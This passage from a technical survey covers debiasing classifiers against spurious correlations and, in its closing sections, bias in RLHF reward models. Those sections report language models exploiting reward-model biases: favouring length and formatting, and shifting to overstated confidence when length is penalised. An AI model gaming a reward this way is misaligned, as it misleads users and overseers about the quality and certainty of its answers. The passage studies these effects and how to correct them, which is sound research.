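CFKD avoids group labels in validation by using feedback accuracy, the share of edited images for which the teacher agrees that the class has changed. This requires a teacher who can classify unusual images correctly, rather than knowledge of the bias. It may suit a medical team that has experts but doesn't know what the network relies on.

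The study doesn't test Just Train Twice, Learning from Failure, or invariant-learning methods such as environment inference, so it can't rank most of the methods that train without group labels. Those methods would still face the same shortage of validation examples.

### A protocol for a fair test

A test of a method that claims to need no group labels could follow these steps:

1. Count the group labels used in training, in validation and for choosing checkpoints, and report the three numbers separately. All three should be zero for the main result.
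2. Fix the selection rule and the range of settings before looking at any test score. Give ERM and simple class balancing the same number of trials.
3. Repeat the selection with group labels and publish both scores, so that readers can see how much the labels contribute.
4. Keep the validation set's natural proportions. A validation set with balanced backgrounds already contains information about the bias.
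5. Report every group's accuracy and size, over several runs. On test sets that reverse the bias, check that the model hasn't reversed it too.
6. Include a dataset in which the core feature is easier to learn than the spurious one, and another with no bias at all. A method that lowers accuracy there is unsafe to use when nobody knows what the bias is.

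## Failures on weak, rare and multiple biases

Waterbirds, Colored MNIST and most other benchmarks have one strong bias that affects nearly every training example. Datasets that weren't designed as tests may have a weak bias, a bias that affects few examples, several biases, or none. It is hard to know which case applies without group labels, so a debiasing method should at least not make the model worse in any of them.

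### Magnitude and prevalence

Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, distinguish between how strong a bias is and how many examples it affects. The magnitude describes one value $a$ of the spurious attribute, such as the colour red. It measures how much the labels of examples with that value differ from the labels in the whole dataset:

$$\rho_a = \text{KL}\big(P(y),\, P(y \mid a)\big) = \sum_y P(y)\, \log \frac{P(y)}{P(y \mid a)}$$

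KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The prevalence is the share of examples whose attribute value has a magnitude above a threshold $\theta$:

$$\text{prevalence} = \sum_{a:\; \rho_a > \theta} P(a)$$

The remaining examples are bias-neutral, because their attribute value barely helps predict the label. Suppose half the photos in a dataset belong to class 1, 5% of all photos have a watermark, and 95% of the watermarked ones belong to class 1. With natural logarithms, the magnitude is 0.83 for photos with a watermark and 0.001 for those without. At a threshold of 0.1, the prevalence is 5%, and the other 95% are bias-neutral.

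Kuang and colleagues found that existing benchmarks have a prevalence of 1 at this threshold, meaning that they contain no bias-neutral examples. Prevalence was much lower in two datasets that were not built to be biased. It was 0.08 in COCO, a large collection of web photos in which skateboards are associated with men, and 0.15 in COMPAS, a set of records from a commercial algorithm that estimates whether offenders will reoffend. In COMPAS, the attribute is race and the label is the risk level.

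They also give a theoretical reason to expect low prevalence. When the attribute and label are both binary, both attribute values can be strongly biased only if the attribute is about as common as the label it goes with. The watermark example doesn't meet this condition, because only 5% of the photos have a watermark but half belong to class 1. Most photos in class 1 therefore have no watermark, so the absence of one can't be strong evidence for class 0.

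Two datasets, each with one chosen pair of attributes, are not enough to show that real biases are usually rare. Kuang and colleagues' own plot of gender and heavy makeup in CelebA looks like the plots of the benchmarks. Hair colour is an intermediate case. Calculated from the training set's group counts, the magnitude is 0.18 for men and 0.03 for women. At a threshold of 0.1, all the women are therefore bias-neutral, and the prevalence is 42%.

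### How error-based weights neglect neutral examples

Learning from Failure needs a biased model that has a low loss on aligned examples and a high loss on conflicting ones. Kuang and colleagues argue that biased models meet this condition on benchmarks partly because the aligned examples greatly outnumber the rest. If most examples are neutral, the biased model can't use the bias on them and learns the core feature instead. Its loss on them falls, and the weight formula gives them little influence on the main model, as it does with aligned examples. Yet neutral examples are a good source of information about the core feature, because the bias doesn't interfere.

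The researchers tested this on versions of Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10 with different biases. Each cell in the table gives the percent accuracy on conflicting examples, then the average accuracy on a balanced test set. The last column gives results for a repair that shuffles pieces of the images shown to the biased model.

| Dataset | Bias in the training data | ERM | Learning from Failure | With shuffling |
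|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | ten colours, each matching 98% of the time | 48.5 / 53.4 | 65.6 / 64.6 | 66.9 / 68.0 |
| Colored MNIST | ten colours, each matching 50% of the time | 91.1 / 91.7 | 68.4 / 69.7 | 91.0 / 91.1 |
| Colored MNIST | one colour, matching 98% of the time | 85.2 / 89.8 | 58.0 / 63.3 | 90.5 / 89.1 |
| Colored MNIST | none | – / 94.1 | – / 70.2 | – / 93.2 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | ten corruptions, 98% | 29.4 / 35.4 | 35.3 / 39.0 | 37.1 / 41.5 |
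| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | ten corruptions, 50% | 62.5 / 64.3 | 55.0 / 55.4 | 62.0 / 62.8 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | one corruption, 98% | 55.9 / 65.1 | 47.7 / 54.1 | 54.8 / 63.1 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | none | – / 67.9 | – / 52.0 | – / 57.3 |

Learning from Failure beat ordinary training only when the bias was strong and affected every image. In the other cases, it lowered average accuracy by 9 to 26 points without improving accuracy on conflicting images. Adding BiasEnsemble, which filters out likely conflicting images before training the biased model, reduced the damage. With ten weakly biased colours, it raised accuracy on conflicting images from 68.4% to 83.6%, still below the 91.1% that ordinary training achieved.

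The results on datasets with one biased colour fit the explanation best. On these datasets, accuracy on neutral images was 90.3% with ordinary training and 63.7% with Learning from Failure. Plots of the weights confirm that the method gave these images little weight.

Neglect of neutral examples can't explain the result with ten weak colours. Kuang and colleagues call this bias low in both magnitude and prevalence, but all ten colours have a magnitude of 0.37. At the threshold of 0.1 used for COCO and COMPAS, the prevalence is therefore 1, and no examples are neutral. More likely, the biased model learned digits as well as colours, as Vandenhirtz and colleagues suspected when they saw a similar drop. The experiments also used the methods' published settings, so better tuning might have avoided some of the loss.

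Just Train Twice had mixed results on data with naturally occurring biases. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Method | MNLI | CivilComments | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 76.4 | 50.9 | 45.6 |
| Just Train Twice | 73.0 | 59.5 | 73.1 |
| Just Train Twice, with the repair | 75.7 | 65.9 | 81.6 |
| Group DRO | 78.7 | 80.2 | 91.5 |

The new result shows a drop on MNLI, where Liu and colleagues reported a gain from 67.9% to 72.6%. Most of the disagreement comes from the ERM baselines, which differ by more than eight points, while the two scores for Just Train Twice are almost the same. The new result is therefore weak evidence that Just Train Twice harms a model on MNLI, though it does show that a well-trained ERM model can match or beat it there.

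### Destroying the core feature

The repair, called Debias in Destruction, changes only the training of the biased model. A transformation $T$ destroys the core feature before the biased model $f_B$ receives the input, so its loss becomes

$$\ell\big(f_B(T(x)),\, y\big)$$

For most datasets, Kuang and colleagues shuffle the patches of each picture or the words of each sentence, as Puli and colleagues had done to build their biased models. This prevents the biased model from learning the core feature from neutral examples, so its loss on them stays high and those examples keep their weight in the main model's training.

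On Colored MNIST, the repair recovered nearly all the accuracy that Learning from Failure had lost on weakly biased and unbiased data. It helped less on Corrupted CIFAR-10, where average accuracy on unbiased data was still 10.6 points lower than with ordinary training. Kuang and colleagues attribute this to the objects' core features, which include texture and colour as well as shape, so shuffling patches leaves some of them intact.

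Accuracy depends heavily on the choice of transformation. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with one biased corruption, patches of size 8 raised average accuracy from 54.1% to 63.1%, but sizes 2, 4 and 16 gave between 53.7% and 55.4%. Training accuracy alone is not enough to pick the right size.

The method requires knowing what the core feature looks like, even though it doesn't require knowing the bias. Shuffling the patches of a portrait would leave the hair colour visible, so for CelebA the researchers converted the biased model's images to grey instead. Choosing how to alter the images is easy when the task is to name a hair colour, but it would be harder for tumour images in which pathologists don't know which visual pattern indicates a mutation.

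### Seven biases at once

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, tested methods on data with several biases. Their Biased MNIST places a digit in one cell of a three-by-three grid. Seven attributes correlate with the digit: its colour, its position, the background colour, the texture, the texture's colour, and the shape and colour of distracting objects in the other cells. Each attribute has ten values and matches the digit in 70% of the training images. In the test set, every attribute is unrelated to the digit.

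| Method | Bias labels in training | Biased MNIST | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 42.0 | 44.8 |
| Learning from Failure | no | 56.6 | 45.1 |
| Spectral decoupling | no | 41.3 | 46.9 |
| IRM | yes | 38.7 | 39.3 |
| Group upweighting | yes | 30.1 | 30.0 |
| Group DRO | yes | 27.2 | 26.4 |

The scores are accuracies in percent, averaged with equal weight for each group. For methods that use bias labels, the scores are averages over separate runs, each with labels for one attribute.

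Learning from Failure had the best result on Biased MNIST, even though each bias is far weaker than in the usual benchmarks. This may be because the seven biases reinforce each other, so that together they can affect training much as one strong bias would. If the attributes vary independently, at least three of the seven match the digit in 97% of the training images, so a network that combines them can predict almost every training label without using the digit itself.

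Labels for one attribute did not help with the others. Shrestha and colleagues measured how much accuracy dropped when an attribute did not match the digit. With group DRO and group upweighting, the drop was small for the labelled attribute but large for the hidden ones. Labelling more attributes didn't solve the problem, and group DRO got worse as more were labelled. Seven attributes with ten values each have ten million combinations, so almost all the groups are empty.

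Position was an exception. The standard convolutional network hardly used it, and accuracy dropped by 2.2 to 8.7 points across methods. Adding layers that give the network each pixel's coordinates increased the drops to between 11.1 and 25.6 points. The network's architecture can therefore affect whether a correlation in the data becomes a bias in the model.

GQA, a dataset of questions about pictures, has biases that nobody can list completely. For example, some answers are common for a given type of question, and some objects often appear together. Each score here is the average of a method's accuracy on common answers and its accuracy on rare answers. Group DRO scored 46.9% with two groups (common and rare answers), 28.6% with one group per answer, and 19.4% with 133,328 narrowly defined groups. Learning from Failure scored 0.3 points above ordinary training, but each method was run once,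 so the difference is weak evidence of an improvement.

Shrestha and colleagues also varied the data used for tuning. They selected models by

$$\text{Acc}(\alpha) = \frac{\sum_g p_g^{\alpha}\, \text{Acc}_g}{\sum_g p_g^{\alpha}}$$

where $p_g$ is group $g$'s share of the data. With $\alpha = 0$ every group counts equally, while $\alpha = 1$ reproduces the training proportions. In CelebA, blond men count for 25% of the score at $\alpha = 0$, 0.9% at $\alpha = 1$ and 91% at $\alpha = -1$. As the researchers varied $\alpha$ from −1 to 2, the selected models' accuracy on blond men changed greatly for group DRO and group upweighting. IRM was more stable, but it didn't improve on ordinary training.

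They could not replicate the published CelebA result for Learning from Failure either. With the default $q = 0.7$ in the biased model's loss, the method correctly classified 86% of blond men but did badly on the other groups. The best setting they found, $q = 0.1$, gave an average accuracy of 77.8% over the four groups, compared with 80.3% for ordinary training.

### When removing one bias strengthens another

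Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that reducing a model's reliance on one bias often increased its reliance on another.

The UrbanCars dataset combines two biases. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each car appears on an urban or country background, next to an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each match the car in 95% of the training images, independently of each other, so both match in 90.25%, only one in 9.5%, and neither in 0.25%.

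The next table shows how many points accuracy falls below its level on data with the training proportions when one or both attributes conflict with the car. Epochs refer to the training of the first or reference model.

| Method | Background conflicts | Object conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Learning from Failure | 11.6 | 18.4 | 63.2 |
| Just Train Twice, 1 epoch | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
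| Just Train Twice, 2 epochs | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| EIIL, 1 epoch | 4.2 | 24.7 | 44.9 |
| EIIL, 2 epochs | 21.5 | 6.8 | 49.6 |
| Group DRO, background labels only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, labels for both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

One extra epoch of ordinary training switched which bias Just Train Twice and EIIL reduced. After one epoch, the network's predictions agreed with the background in 82.6% of validation images and with the object in 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. Errors after one epoch therefore come mostly from the background bias, while after two epochs many also come from the object bias, so no single stopping point isolates both.

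Worst-group accuracy can miss this effect. In UrbanCars the worst group is usually one in which both attributes conflict, and every method in the table reduced the gap for that group. Worst-group accuracy can therefore improve while the model becomes less accurate on cars next to an unusual object.

The researchers also found an unintended bias in ImageNet. Many training photos of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, and networks had learned to associate it with cartons. Adding a similar watermark to all the test photos lowered the accuracy of one ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 49.4%.

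Their own method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate final layer for each type of bias, using images edited to change that bias, and learns how to combine the layers for each test image. On UrbanCars, it reduced the three gaps to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. It needs no group labels, but someone has to know the types of bias and how to edit images to change them.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, gives a simple explanation for the effect in a linear model. The core feature and the biases each contribute to the score, and a bias that suggests the right label can make up for one that suggests the wrong label. If a feature agrees with the label with probability $\rho$ and the features are otherwise independent, its contribution has size

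$$s = \log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

Suppose the core feature agrees with the label 90% of the time, the background 95% and the object 93%. Their contributions are 2.20, 2.94 and 2.59. For a car on its usual background next to a conflicting object, the margin is 2.20 + 2.94 − 2.59 = 2.55, so the model is correct. Training on images with random backgrounds removes the background's contribution, which lowers the margin to 2.20 − 2.59 = −0.39, and the model misclassifies the car. If both attributes conflict, the same change raises the margin from −3.33 to −0.39. In this additive model, removing a bias never lowers worst-group accuracy, but it can turn correct predictions in other groups into errors.

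Alavi tested the rule on a version of Waterbirds with an added watermark bias. Removing the background bias lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark conflicted with the label, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Removing both biases raised it to 98.2%. In another test with eight artificial biases, removing four lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on groups where only the other four conflicted with the label. Alavi states that AI tools helped develop the theory and proofs and helped design and run the experiments, so independent replication would be valuable.

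### Three biases in language inference

Combining remedies for several biases can fail even when all the biases are known. *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2020) trained a biased model for each of three known biases in MNLI: shared words, patterns in the hypothesis alone, and sentence length. It then used these models separately and together. The table gives accuracy in percent on HANS, which tests for reliance on shared words, and on ordinary MNLI data.

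| Training method | HANS | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.8 | 83.5 |
| Product of experts, shared words | 71.0 | 82.8 |
| Product of experts, hypothesis alone | 63.8 | 83.3 |
| Product of experts, sentence length | 59.5 | 80.9 |
| Reweighting by all three | 54.6 | 84.0 |
| Product of experts with all three | 61.5 | 81.2 |
| Ensemble of three separately debiased models | 72.5 | 84.5 |

Both ways of combining the biased models during training did worse on HANS than ordinary training. The reweighting method multiplies three weights, which may remove examples that the main model needs, because an example that conflicts with one bias can align with another. For example, a pair of sentences that share many words but contradict each other gets a weight of 0.9 if the word-overlap model gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.1. But if the hypothesis contains a negation and the hypothesis-only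 model gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.9, the combined weight falls to 0.09.

The ensemble avoids this conflict by training three main models, each on data reweighted for one bias, and combining their predictions, but all three have to run whenever the system is used. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues had more success correcting for two biases in a single product, so the failure isn't inevitable. Sentence length may be a particularly poor bias to remove, since correcting for it alone lowered accuracy on HANS.

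### Newer methods and several unknown biases

Few tests involve several unknown biases at once. *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025) observes that methods for this case have only recently appeared and mainly suit synthetic images. *MiMu* (2025) presents a method for reducing several biases in transformers but leaves open how those biases interact. New methods are also still tested on the easier case of a single bias. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026), for example, reports an improvement from 66.1% to 90.4% without bias labels on coloured digits, where 99.7% of the images align with the bias.

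Alavi's 2026 experiments offer a more demanding comparison and include MD-PEEL, which looks for biases by examining a classifier's mistakes. An image-captioning model describes the images that are difficult for the classifier and those it classifies confidently. A language model turns differences between the two sets of descriptions into hypotheses, such as "forest background", and an image editor adds or removes the suspected feature. If the edit changes the classifier's scores more than irrelevant edits do, MD-PEEL retrains the classifier on edited images. Another model checks that the edits leave the object itself unchanged.

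The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent. Spawrious is an image dataset in which the location is the spurious attribute. The scores are for its many-to-many version, where several locations are correlated with several classes.

| Method | Group labels | UrbanCars | Waterbirds | CelebA | Spawrious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 20.0 | 74.1 | 44.8 | 34.1 |
| ShortcutProbe | no | 88.5 | 85.6 | 82.4 | 32.7 |
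| MD-PEEL, exact edits | no | 94.1 | 93.5 | – | – |
| MD-PEEL, generated edits | no | 72.0 | 80.0 | 42.8 | 46.5 |
| Just Train Twice | yes | 71.2 | 80.6 | 49.8 | 26.6 |
| Group DRO | yes | 80.5 | 86.3 | 87.6 | 40.2 |
| DFR | yes | 86.9 | 92.2 | 89.9 | 44.1 |

MD-PEEL's 94.1% on UrbanCars comes from a favourable setup, in which it chose from a list of edits that already contained exact replacements for the background and the object. With generated edits, it did about as well as Just Train Twice on UrbanCars, and its three runs ranged from 64.8% to 76.8%. ShortcutProbe, a 2025 method that uses only class labels for validation, did much better on UrbanCars but no better than ERM on Spawrious.

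MD-PEEL usually identified the right bias, including both biases in UrbanCars. Editing was the main obstacle, since only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the background to the other type. On CelebA, it flagged gender as a possible bias, but the direct gender edit failed the checks in one run and every edit failed them in the other two, so the hair-colour classifier still relied on gender.

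## Bias in reward models for language models

Dataset bias also affects the reward models used to train language models. A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. It learns from pairs of responses in which someone has chosen the better one. Reinforcement learning then adjusts a language model so that its responses score higher, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the chosen responses tend to be longer, more flattering or more heavily formatted, these features can become spurious attributes, and the language model then learns to produce more of them.

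### The Bradley–Terry formula

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns two scores into a probability. For a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the probability of the observed choice and the training loss are

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad L_{\text{BT}} = -\log P(y_w \succ y_l)$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$.

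Suppose someone asks whether a medicine is safe with alcohol. The chosen response gives a clear warning and the rejected one is vague, so the reward model scores the chosen response 1.0 higher for its content. If both have the same length, the predicted probability that the chosen response is preferred is $\sigma(1.0) = 0.73$, and the loss is 0.31. The gradient on the score difference has size 1 − 0.73 = 0.27.

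Now suppose the reward model also adds 0.01 for every token (a word or part of a word), and the chosen response is 200 tokens longer. The difference grows to 3.0, the probability rises to 0.95, and the gradient shrinks to 0.05. This leaves little signal for learning about content, as in gradient starvation. If the vague response were 200 tokens longer instead, the difference would be −1.0 and the reward model would score the wrong response higher.

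### How a slight preference becomes a strong bias

The bias in preference data can be mild. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier figures that the chosen response is the longer one in 56% to 63% of pairs across open preference datasets. In Waterbirds, the background matches the bird 95% of the time. Under the condition given earlier for networks that are approximately linear in their weights, a feature that agrees with the label 60% of the time is learned faster than the core feature only if it is five times as strong. Length may meet that condition, since it is much easier to detect than helpfulness.

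Reward models can learn a formatting bias from even less data. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, used a preference dataset in which a bold response was falsely labeled better than the same text without bold in 0.7% of the pairs, and a list was falsely labeled better than the same text without a list in 1.4%. An ordinary reward model trained on this data preferred the bold version in 89.0% of test pairs and the list in 92.5%. Without the false pairs, the figures were 49.0% and 52.5%. The false pairs probably had such a large effect because their two responses differed only in format, so no other feature could explain the label.

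Reinforcement learning can then amplify the bias. To limit this, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original language model, called the reference model. With $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the probabilities that the new and original models give to a response, training maximises the average of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, tested this on a summarisation task. Summaries averaged 51 in length with $\beta = 0.05$ and 220 with no penalty, and GPT-4 preferred the shorter ones 58% of the time.

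Training without a separate reward model does not avoid spurious correlations. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on preference pairs, while KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization) uses responses individually labelled good or bad. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared both with supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers. It used synthetic tasks in mathematics, constrained instruction-following and answering questions from documents, with spurious correlation set to 10% or 90%. Models often, but not always, did worse at 90%. No method was best throughout. DPO and KTO were relatively robust in mathematics, while supervised fine-tuning did better on complex tasks with a lot of context.

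### A small expert that learns length

Shen and colleagues adapted the product of experts to reward models. Their method has three steps:

1. Set up a main expert with 7 billion parameters and a biased expert with 560 million. Add random noise to the biased expert's input vectors and give it a higher learning rate.
2. Train both experts together on the preference pairs, using their combined score.
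3. Discard the biased expert and use the main one to train the language model.

The noise obscures the meaning of a response but does not change its number of tokens. The method does not require anyone to supply lengths, although the researchers designed the biased expert with length in mind.

With $r_\phi$ for the main expert's score and $r_\psi$ for the biased expert's, they write the combined score and loss as

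$$\hat r = \text{softmax}(\log r_\phi + \log r_\psi), \qquad L = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over all pairs. Taken literally, this requires positive scores, but a reward model's linear output layer can also produce negative ones. The idea is easier to follow if the experts' preference probabilities are multiplied, as in the general product derivation. Their score differences $\Delta$ then add up:

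$$L = -\log\sigma(\Delta_\phi + \Delta_\psi)$$

Once the biased expert has learned how often the longer response is chosen, the gradients that push the main expert to reward length and those that push it not to can cancel, as they did for the spurious weight in the two-weight model.

This only works if the biased expert is the one that learns length. In the additive version, the loss depends on the sum of the two experts' differences, so it would be just as low if they swapped roles. The difference in size, the noise and the learning rates must therefore determine which expert learns length.

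The table shows the 2023 results on prompts from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. The lengths are probably in characters, since the limit was 512 tokens. The last two columns give the rank correlation between length and reward.

| Language model | Length before RLHF | Length, ordinary reward model | Length, product | Correlation, ordinary | Correlation, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
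| BLOOMZ | 502 | 513 | 507 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| LLaMA | 468 | 503 | 485 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Alpaca | 513 | 689 | 586 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the method reduced the length bias but did not remove it. For Alpaca, human judges gave the new responses a win rate of 57.5% against ordinary RLHF and 54.2% against the model before RLHF, counting ties as half a win. The judges evaluated only a limited number of responses.

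The reward model's accuracy barely rose, from 66.9% to at most 67.5%. In the same ablation, the biased expert scored about 66.7%. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found that the chosen response was longer in 58% of the pairs in a test set from the same source. A model that used only length would therefore score about 58%, so the biased expert had evidently also learned part of what makes a response good.

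### Later methods and what they need to know

Four later methods use more explicit information about the bias.

FiMi-RM, the method of Zhao and colleagues, requires the bias to be named as length. It first trains an ordinary reward model, then fits a small network $f$ that predicts the reward from the response's length alone. The two networks then take turns training, and the reward model minimises

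$$L_{\text{BT}} + \big|\rho\big(r, f(\text{length})\big)\big|$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation within a batch. Because $f$ can be a curve, the method can correct more than a constant reward per token. In the fitted curve, reward rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens and then levelled off.

DIR, from Li and colleagues, works with any bias that someone can label for each pair, such as which response is longer or contains a flattering phrase. A small classifier tries to predict this label $b$ from the reward model's internal features $h$. The reward model minimises

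$$L_{\text{BT}} + \lambda\, \hat I(h; b)$$

where $\hat I$ is an estimated upper limit on the mutual information, a measure of how much the features reveal about the label. Unlike a correlation, mutual information also captures non-linear links.

In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) assume that hidden variables generate each text and that some of them are independent of the bias. Their method, CARD, learns to separate these variables from the rest and trains the reward model on them alone. They prove that this separation is possible in principle if the bias has a label with at least two values that affect the other variables strongly enough.

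They also prove a result for unnamed biases, which requires several human labellers whose rewards are linear in the hidden variables. Every labeller must use all the core variables, and no spurious variable may influence all of them. If every labeller favoured long responses, for example, length would look like a core feature. The result is consistent with the earlier impossibility result because the labellers' identities provide the extra information. The experiments on text cover only named biases.

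Patterning, the method of Wang and colleagues, changes the weights of the training pairs. It starts by sampling many slightly different versions of a trained reward model. For each training pair $z$ and each benchmark loss $\phi$, it then estimates the susceptibility

$$\chi_z(\phi) = -\text{Cov}\big[\phi,\; \ell_z - L\big]$$

where $\ell_z$ is the loss on the pair and $L$ the average training loss. A negative value means that giving the pair more weight should lower the benchmark loss. The researchers choose which losses should rise or fall, calculate weights that should produce those changes, and train again. Nobody has to label the bias in the training data, but the benchmark must expose it. They used RM-Bench, which contains short, detailed and formatted versions of the same answers. Its hard part pairs a correct answer with a wrong one in a more elaborate style.

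The next table gives one or two results for each method. They come from different models and tests, so they don't rank the methods.

| Method | Measure | Ordinary reward model | Debiased |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiMi-RM | accuracy when the rejected response is longer | 56.9% | 65.7% |
| DIR | correlation between length and reward | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| DIR | preference for bold over identical plain text | 89.0% | 51.2% |
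| CARD | lowest accuracy as the link between flattery and correctness varies | 47% | 63% |
| Patterning | accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench | 42.4% | 56.6% |

DIR nearly eliminated the artificial formatting bias but only slightly reduced the natural length bias. CARD's reward model used BERT, a small language model by current standards, and its 63% accuracy is not far above guessing.

Patterning raised accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench but lowered it by 14 points on the easy part, where the correct answer has the more elaborate style. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Because RM-Bench also supplied Patterning's targets, a separate benchmark is a useful check. On RewardBench 2, the score fell by 1.4 points. The weights calculated for a model with 9 billion parameters also reduced the bias in versions with 2 and 27 billion, and to a lesser extent in a model from another family.

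Li and colleagues also tested Shen and colleagues' product of experts. They trained two language models with different reward models and averaged accuracy over nine benchmarks. The product of experts raised the average by 0.3 and 2.2 points over the starting models, and DIR raised it by 3.4 and 3.6. For the first language model, about three quarters of DIR's gain came from TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, where accuracy rose from 32.6% to 55.9%, so the average makes the improvement look broader than it was.

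### When length reflects quality

A longer response is sometimes better because it includes an explanation or evidence that the shorter one lacks. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people often prefer detail and sometimes ask for it, so the right correlation between length and reward may not be zero.

Removing length bias can lower a reward model's accuracy. With the Qwen2.5-7B model, FiMi-RM lowered accuracy from 80.7% to 73.6% on pairs where the chosen response was longer, and overall accuracy from 70.1% to 69.8%. The FiMi-RM paper attributes the drop to the loss of a shortcut. After DPO with the new reward model's choices, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 58.6% to 62.2%, while average response length fell from 254 to 174 tokens. These results support that interpretation, but the accuracy figures alone can't show whether the model lost a shortcut or information about quality.

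A fixed penalty per token can do more damage. Li and colleagues subtracted 0.001 per token from the reward and tested two language models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that often require several written steps. With the penalty, one model's accuracy fell from 83.9% to 76.0%, but the other's rose from 74.8% to 77.2%.

CARD has a related limitation because it treats every hidden variable that depends on the bias label as spurious. If the label is response length and detailed explanations make responses longer, CARD would discard the level of detail too.

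### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

Correcting a reward model for one bias can make the language model exploit another, much as image classifiers switch between shortcuts. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, demonstrated this with a length penalty. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. The reward was

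$$\tilde R(x,y) = R_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{tokens}}{100}$$

with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 or 8 and four runs for each value. The table compares no penalty with the strongest one.

| Measure | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
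| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, did not change, and flattery showed no statistically significant change. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the original model's level, so the penalty caused their decline.

The reason is less clear. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the pressure to score well moved from length to confidence. But expressions of doubt take up tokens, so a length penalty also discourages them directly. The rise in confidence was also small compared with the 15-point drop in accuracy, which may have come partly from shorter answers leaving out useful reasoning.

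Their theory explains why a test on a fixed set of responses can miss such effects. The outcome also depends on how features are correlated in the reference model's responses. Suppose length and confidence are normally distributed with variance 1, the reward gives each a weight of 1, and $\beta = 1$. If their correlation is −0.5, because expressing doubts makes responses longer, training raises both averages 0.5 above the reference model's. Removing the reward for length before training doubles the rise in average confidence to 1.0 and lowers average length to 0.5 below the reference model's. If the features are uncorrelated, average confidence rises by 1.0 with or without this correction.

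Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same reward model and correction can lead to success, substitution or a loss of quality, depending only on the reference model. Scores on a fixed dataset are identical in all three cases, even if the evaluator knows each response's true quality. Measuring the trained language model's quality and other biases, with and without the correction, distinguishes the outcomes.

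They also re-tested a published correction that estimates the effect of length after training and subtracts it. Across five reward models, it reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. But among responses to the same prompt, the four strongest corrected models favoured shorter ones, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original one. When they used one of the reward models to choose the highest-scoring of several responses to each GSM8K problem, the correction lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points.

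Correcting several named biases together helps, but the corrections can weaken each other. Li and colleagues trained reward models on data with an added link between preference and the phrase "Yes, you are right," then tested them with the phrase added to rejected responses. Accuracy was 82.6% for an ordinary reward model, 88.6% after correcting for flattery alone, and 84.4% after correcting for flattery and length.

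Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none that reported enough to rule out substitution. They recommend testing a corrected reward model with at least two reference models and reporting changes in length, confidence and flattery along with accuracy. Even then, a bias that nobody measured could have grown.
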